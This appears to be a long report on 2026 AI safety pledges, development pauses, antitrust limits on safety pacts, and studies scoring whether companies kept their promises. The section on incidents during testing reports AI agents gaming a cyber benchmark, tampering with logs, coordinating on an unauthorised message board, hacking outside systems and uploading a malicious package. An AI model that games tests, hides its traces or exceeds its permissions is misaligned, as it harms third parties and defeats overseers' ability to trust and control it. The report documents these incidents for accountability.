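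The February version of Anthropic's policy reverses the clause. Anthropic starts from a lower level of safety and promises to do more in three situations:

- If it has a clear lead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
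- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless company, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Yet this is when a promise to delay would matter most. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so the wording may have changed.

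### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two developers each stopped training twice while their rivals continued. None would ever do this if developers always behaved like A and B in a single round.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorised actions in security tests |
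| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The summer pauses followed accidents. If both companies had carried on as before, they would have risked another break-in, which could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. Their staff were also worried. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Both companies used their pauses to introduce systems that can automatically stop a model that misbehaves.

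OpenAI's first pause evidently didn't solve the problem, because the company had to stop again a few weeks later, as it disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic announced its summer pause only afterwards, too late for a rival to pause in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions that each company makes as it goes along.

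Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by fear of another accident. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers over a delay of that length, but one of its main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft, which is also in the company's commercial interest.

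The delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave a median estimate that it would set back dangerous capabilities by two to three days. This is consistent with Amodei's account, because a company can fall six weeks behind with one model while its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

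Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, but they suggest that developers have so far chosen restraints that slow progress only a little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

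### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and its rivals then compete with it on safety. He also accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

Some evidence suggests that companies do copy each other's precautions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own in 2023. Eleven companies had followed by early 2026, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks by law. But most of the eleven published theirs after the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies had promised to do so, so it is hard to know how many were following Anthropic's example and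 how many were keeping that promise.

Safeguards that cost money are better evidence than a framework, which is only a document. In May 2025 Anthropic began protecting its most capable models with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Bengio and colleagues found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Those developers may have copied a rival, or they may all have seen the same danger and feared the same lawsuits.

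Besides setting an example, a leader can make safety cheaper. In the two-firm race, each firm gains $22 billion by cutting safety. If A published a method that made full safety $23 billion cheaper for both firms, a careful firm would earn $71 billion instead of $48 billion against a careful rival, and $33 billion instead of $10 billion against one that cut safety. A firm that cut safety would earn only $70 billion or $32 billion in the same two cases, so both firms would be careful even without a commitment. Real savings will rarely be this large, but smaller ones still reduce the gain from breaking a commitment.

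Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company was publicly traded by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei published other plans at the same time. Customers may react differently if a rival releases a much better model first.

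Developers are also less likely to copy a competitor's delay than its new safeguard. Copying a published classifier costs much less than inventing one, but a developer that matches a six-week delay loses the full six weeks. It has little reason to accept that loss unless it expects the other developers to wait as well.

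## How antitrust law limits agreements between rivals

A developer might accept a six-week delay if its rivals agreed to wait too. In the United States, that agreement could be illegal. *Antitrust law* protects customers by making companies compete, and it is especially strict with rivals who agree to compete less.

Suppose developers A and B, from the race example, were choosing whether to keep their prices high or cut them, with the same profits for each combination of choices as in the race. Both would gain from an agreement to keep prices high, but each would be tempted to break it. Such an agreement is a *cartel*, and the law forbids it because customers are better off when A and B compete. A safety pact solves the same problem for the firms and differs from a cartel only in its effect on everyone else, which a court may find hard to judge.

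### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A company acting alone can't break section 1 of the Sherman Act. If company A delays a model, and company B reads about it and delays its own, each has made its own decision. But a spoken agreement counts, even if it is only A's chief executive saying over dinner "we'll wait if you will" and B's replying "fine". Without a record of the conversation, a court can still infer an agreement from the companies' behaviour, for example when each did something that made sense only if it knew the other would do the same.

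Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. Suppose several developers adopt a common test for whether a model helps people make weapons, and a customer sues. The customer has to show that the test harms competition, perhaps by shutting out small developers. The developers can answer that the test helps buyers compare models. The customer can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have helped buyers just as well.

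Developers have to defend an agreement by its effects on competition, which is a problem when its purpose is safety. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a Supreme Court case about an association of engineers that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them, but no developer could count on it.

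Companies that lose an antitrust suit can owe customers three times their loss. Suppose a joint slowdown makes a chatbot subscription worth $3 a month less to each of ten million subscribers for a year. Their total loss is $360 million, so the companies would owe $1.08 billion, and the court could make any one of them pay all of it. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

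### Four kinds of safety cooperation

Sharing vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk, because a warning about a jailbreak doesn't limit what anyone sells. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause problems. The risk comes from whatever else a report contains. If a company tells a rival that its next model has a weakness and will go on sale in March at half the current price, the rival could use the date and price to avoid competing. The Frontier Model Forum reduces this risk by limiting how members may use each other's information.

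Common testing standards are usually lawful too, but companies can use a standard to keep out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes in its electrical code. The proposal failed by four votes, and a maker of plastic pipes later won antitrust damages. AI developers would be in a similar position if they designed a safety test that only their own models could pass.

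A company can lawfully refuse to release a model that falls below some standard if it makes that decision on its own. If companies promise each other not to release such models, they are agreeing to limit what customers can buy, and a court might treat that as a restriction on output. The Seoul commitments leave the thresholds to each company, which reduces the antitrust risk but makes them a weaker safety measure.

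Jointly slowing development carries the most risk. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little risk.
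- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If the companies sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court might condemn it as a plain restriction on output.

Han and colleagues found that promises to be careful work well only when backed by penalties. But penalties, inspections and duties to notify rivals would also be strong evidence of an illegal agreement, so measures that stop members from cheating also make the pact easier to prove in court.

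Antitrust enforcers have treated slower innovation as a harm before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced smog. The companies, which had presented the programme as a way to clean the air faster, settled without admitting the allegation. The case gives courts reason to be suspicious of rivals who say they are cooperating in the public interest.

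Keeping a promise in OpenAI's charter could break antitrust law. The charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to agree to accept its help, which could create an unlawful agreement.

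### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

In summer 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei went further on 12 September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models and use the time to make them safer. Amodei proposed three steps:

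1. Companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that evening. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down.

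According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

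On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages for a class of customers and a court order against the alleged agreement. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

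The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and say the companies made their agreement "in public". They also argue that the companies showed they knew the legal risk by discussing a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. If a court accepts this argument, a chief executive who publicly asks whether a safety agreement is legal could create evidence against the company.

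The case has weaknesses. "We should slow down" and "I agree" don't specify how much, when or for how long, and the weeks of contact may have concerned only security or testing. After the essay, OpenAI paused some work in late September and Anthropic delayed a model in November, which looks more like two separate decisions than a joint plan. The customers would also have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without an agreement. Still, a court can find an agreement without written terms, and the companies' private messages might contain evidence that their public statements lack. There seems to have been no public ruling by early December 2026.

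### The request for an exemption

Some senators had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued.

The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A *moat* is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of trying to protect their own position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted whether companies were sincere in asking for stricter regulation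 while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

A company worried about the next six months could sensibly ask for both, because a law could take years and a private agreement could apply until it passed. But the two requests also fit Ferguson's suspicion, because an exemption would give the companies control over the limits, and a law would make their competitors obey similar limits.

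By the end of November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated his second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Neither requires an agreement between rivals. An antitrust lawyer would have recommended both, though Amodei may not have chosen them for legal reasons.

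### Should the law change?

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies should get special protection if they agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they give only a rough idea of expert opinion.

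Those who want to keep the law as it is argue that courts can already distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One panellist suggested leaving safety to a standards body, and another preferred government regulation because developers had already shown that their incentives didn't make them safe. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This argument is convincing for shared tests and warnings but less so for a joint pause, which a court might rule illegal before hearing anything about safety.

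Guidance would let companies know in advance how the agencies intended to treat them. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines for cooperation between competitors, calling them outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies were holding a public inquiry on the subject, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Agencies can update guidance more easily than Congress can rewrite a law, but they can also withdraw it, and it doesn't stop customers from suing.

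Felstead suggests that Congress could permit limits on output if companies can show that the limits reduce a specific risk, and if the process is open, temporary and subject to review. For example, a law might allow a 90-day pause after a model fails a published test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and let an agency end the pause at any time. Such a law wouldn't let companies slow all AI development just because they felt it was moving too fast. A general slowdown is much closer to what Amodei wanted, and would need a far broader exemption.

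Critics think an antitrust exemption would mainly help the companies that want it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race down when the company was winning it.

A slowdown could be profitable. If four developers each planned to spend $12 billion on new models next year and agreed to halve the pace, each might save $6 billion while selling its existing models at the same price. But if only the leaders slowed down, other companies could catch up, so a voluntary pact would shrink the leaders' "moat" unless the government also restrained everyone else. The risk of a cartel is therefore greatest when the pact includes every company that could offer customers a better model,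 which is also when the pact would do most for safety.

### What companies can do without a new law

Companies already have several kinds of legal protection, though none clearly covers a private agreement to slow down.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A specific plan, if the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to challenge it | Lawsuits by customers and states |
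| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, from per se treatment and, if companies notify the government, from triple damages | Agreements that restrict output |
| 2004 law on standards bodies | A standards body, in much the same way | The companies that take part in it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing cyber threats and defences | Warnings about other dangers, such as help with pathogens |
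| Defense Production Act | Voluntary agreements that the government organises and supervises for national defence | Anything outside the approved plan |
| Joint lobbying | Asking the government for a law, even one that limits competition | Private agreements made in the meantime |

A review letter suits companies with a detailed plan. In 2020 the Justice Department used one to tell a group of drug makers that it wouldn't challenge them for sharing information about factories that could produce COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange prices. AI developers could ask for a similar letter about testing each other's unreleased models, though they would have to describe the plan to the government and wait for an answer.

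If developers set up a joint standards authority, the law on standards bodies could protect the authority but not its members. The cybersecurity law gives stronger protection, and Felstead thinks it might cover some sharing of AI safety research. But Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so companies can't rely on it for long-term plans.

The Defense Production Act may be the best existing route for closer cooperation, because officials take part and the attorney general has to agree that nothing less restrictive would work. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials had known about and approved their efforts to raise prices. Likewise, the president's approval of the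 White House Accord doesn't exempt its signatories from the Sherman Act.

The surest protection from antitrust liability is a law that requires the pause because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Such a law would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary pact.

### The European Union

European law has a similar ban in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although all three had the technology to do better. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers that agree on a low safety standard could face similar penalties.

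Under EU law, companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. The EU also favours joint research between companies with complementary skills. EU law is therefore more open than American law to a safety standard that makes products better, but a general slowdown would still be hard to defend as technical progress. A global pact would have to comply with both EU and American law.

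### Deterrent or excuse?

Antitrust law probably discourages some useful cooperation. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on safety standards, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. But both companies also had commercial secrets to protect, and their later plan for a second round also covered only commercial models. Nobody has shown how much more they would have shared without antitrust law.

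The legal risk of shared tests looks too small to justify refusing them. In the earlier example, six developers saved $25 million each by splitting the cost of a $30 million test. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1.08 billion judgment would cost the group only about $1.1 million on average. If a joint slowdown had a 30% chance of the same judgment, the average cost would be $324 million, and a court could also order the companies to end the pact. A lawyer could reasonably approve the test and reject the slowdown.

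Secrecy and competition also give developers reasons not to cooperate, but antitrust law is a more respectable reason to give in public. One way to judge whether antitrust law is what holds a company back is to check whether it takes safety measures that need no agreement with rivals, such as publishing reports of its own incidents, letting independent evaluators inspect its training, or delaying a dangerous model.

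## Whether companies have kept their promises

AI companies can keep most of the promises they have made since 2023 without making agreements with rivals, so antitrust law rarely stops them. Researchers have tried to find out which companies kept their promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

### Turning a promise into a score

To check a promise, someone must first decide what counts as keeping it. In one 2023 promise to the White House, companies said they would empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits this promise into four yes-or-no questions. Only Google and Inflection got a yes on the first, which required a company to name a trust and safety team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources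 or the authority to deal with risks.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 questions and asked them about the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

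The two researchers gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time, so the researchers' result was roughly halfway between guesswork and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. If two people who have studied a promise can't agree on whether a company kept it, the company may not know either.

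A "no" means only that the search found no adequate public evidence. A company that kept its model weights on isolated computers and told nobody would get a "no", while one that published a good description of its security but let dozens of contractors copy the files would get a "yes". Only one of the eight promises was to publish reports, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly.

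The method can also produce generous scores. Meta got a yes for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies got a yes for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

### How the White House signatories scored

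The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple last with 13.3%.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. But half of them got these points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but zero in the abstract. At least ten companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief.

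The next-lowest score was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicize it. Eight companies had published no evidence of a reward program that covered their AI systems.

Companies also scored better where publishing information helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk on the White House's list, and only those two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

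### Why the first signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The difference is equivalent to about seven of the 30 questions.

The July companies' two extra months to act probably explain little of the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff for evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the promises suited the July group's business better. Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software to other organisations, so a promise to guard a frontier model's weights is less relevant to their work. The July group also included some of the world's largest companies, which can afford staff to write safety reports.

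Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is another possible explanation. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum's technical guidance or pressure from other members may have helped them. But part of the difference comes from the scoring itself. One question, worth 3.3 percentage points, was whether a company shares information on risks, and most of the companies that got a yes got it because they were members.

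Inflection signed in July but never joined the Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the September average. Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. Still, its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. The data can't show whether the Forum made its members more open or whether companies that were already open founded it.

### Who published a safety framework

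The main promise from the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit, and 12 published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise can have led to at most nine of the 12.

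METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by about March 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight signatories without a proper framework, including all three Chinese ones.

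A company could also publish a framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework got 0% for no mention, 25% for partial coverage and 100% for perfect coverage, and wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

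Of the 12 frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI's with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's came last with 8%. Low scores aren't surprising, because AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop their methods. But a framework that combined the best clause on each point from all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more by copying one another.

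The companies had expressly promised in Seoul to say how much risk would be too much, but their frameworks were especially weak on this, and all 12 scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way of measuring them. The frameworks did better on specifying who decides whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

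They also scored only the documents, and they warn that companies may do more or less than they wrote. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks to remove promises they would otherwise break. The draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, from August 2025, no longer contained those limits.

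### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on more than their written promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

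No company got better than a C+. The table compares the grades with the two earlier sets of scores.

| Company | White House promises (evidence to end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
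| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

OpenAI scored 83% because it had published evidence of keeping most of a list of fairly easy promises, but it got a C because experts thought its precautions fell well short of what the danger requires. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns, but all three depend heavily on what companies publish, so they could all be biased towards companies that publish a lot.

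The institute found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral had still not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute behind the Index has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A panel less worried about such risk might have given higher grades for the same evidence. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

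Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Open weights make independent testing easier, although they also make safeguards easier to remove. But releasing weights doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It couldn't grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

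The Future of Life Institute hopes the Index will put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that their growing participation "shows that they care", though he has an interest in believing this. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, stopped in 2026, when its grade fell from a D to an F.

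### What went wrong during testing

OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment and ranked first in that area, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat on any of its tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running in separate test environments, used an unauthorised message board.

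Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

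These companies were doing what they had promised. The White House's 2023 list included testing for cyberattack skills, and a researcher using the 30 questions would have counted these tests in the companies' favour. But the promises covered what to test for and included almost nothing about keeping the tests from harming other people. The incidents are clearer evidence of a gap in the promises than of a broken promise.

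They also don't show that these four companies were the most careless. A company that runs few tests has few accidents during testing, and a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never notice the accidents they cause. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. An index that marked companies down for every incident they disclosed would favor companies that didn't disclose theirs.

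OpenAI was weaker on reporting incidents. It had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. In July, it learned from the victim that its own agents had carried out an attack.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at its offices. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had more access than any of the 2023 promises required. But OpenAI decided which week counted as part of the incident, and the investigators came only after the damage was done. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent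 researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks after the investigators published their report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about the investigators.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared or with whom.

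Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work there.

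Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against someone whose work embarrasses it. To decide between them, an outsider would need to read the messages and the policy, and find out how OpenAI treated other employees who broke it.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce confidentiality, because it can't safely give evaluators more access if its staff may pass on anything they like. But evaluators who spend six days in a company depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer only what is asked, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.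 A company could therefore keep its promise of access, with no drop in any public score, even though outsiders learned less from that access.

### Did signing change anything?

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it would have done anyway. In the White House study, Apple received a yes on four questions: it had joined the government's consortium, described what its models could do, done some safety research and taken steps to protect privacy. But it had already been advertising its privacy protections for years before it signed.

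Suppose companies that sign a promise follow 40% of the recommended practices beforehand and 65% two years later, while similar companies that didn't sign go from 30% to 50% over the same period. Then 20 points of the signers' 25-point gain probably came from something else, such as better tools or pressure from customers, and the promise added only about five.

Most of the data needed to tell whether signing changed AI companies' behavior is missing. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it signed. Almost every large American developer has signed some commitment, so there are few similar companies that haven't signed to compare them with. Research on Responsible Care used both a comparison group and official emissions data.

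The best evidence that a promise changed behaviour comes from the timing of the Seoul frameworks. Nine companies published their first framework within about ten months of the summit, several of them just before the deadline. The six that had published nothing by then still had nothing at the end of 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. This is what one would expect if the deadline made companies act but missing it had no consequences. Some of the nine might have published a framework anyway to prepare for regulation, but then it is hard to explain why none of the other six did so after the deadline.

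The promise made no visible difference in China, where the three signatories had published no more than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. These companies answer mainly to Chinese regulators, who have their own reporting rules, so a promise made at a foreign summit may have mattered less to them.
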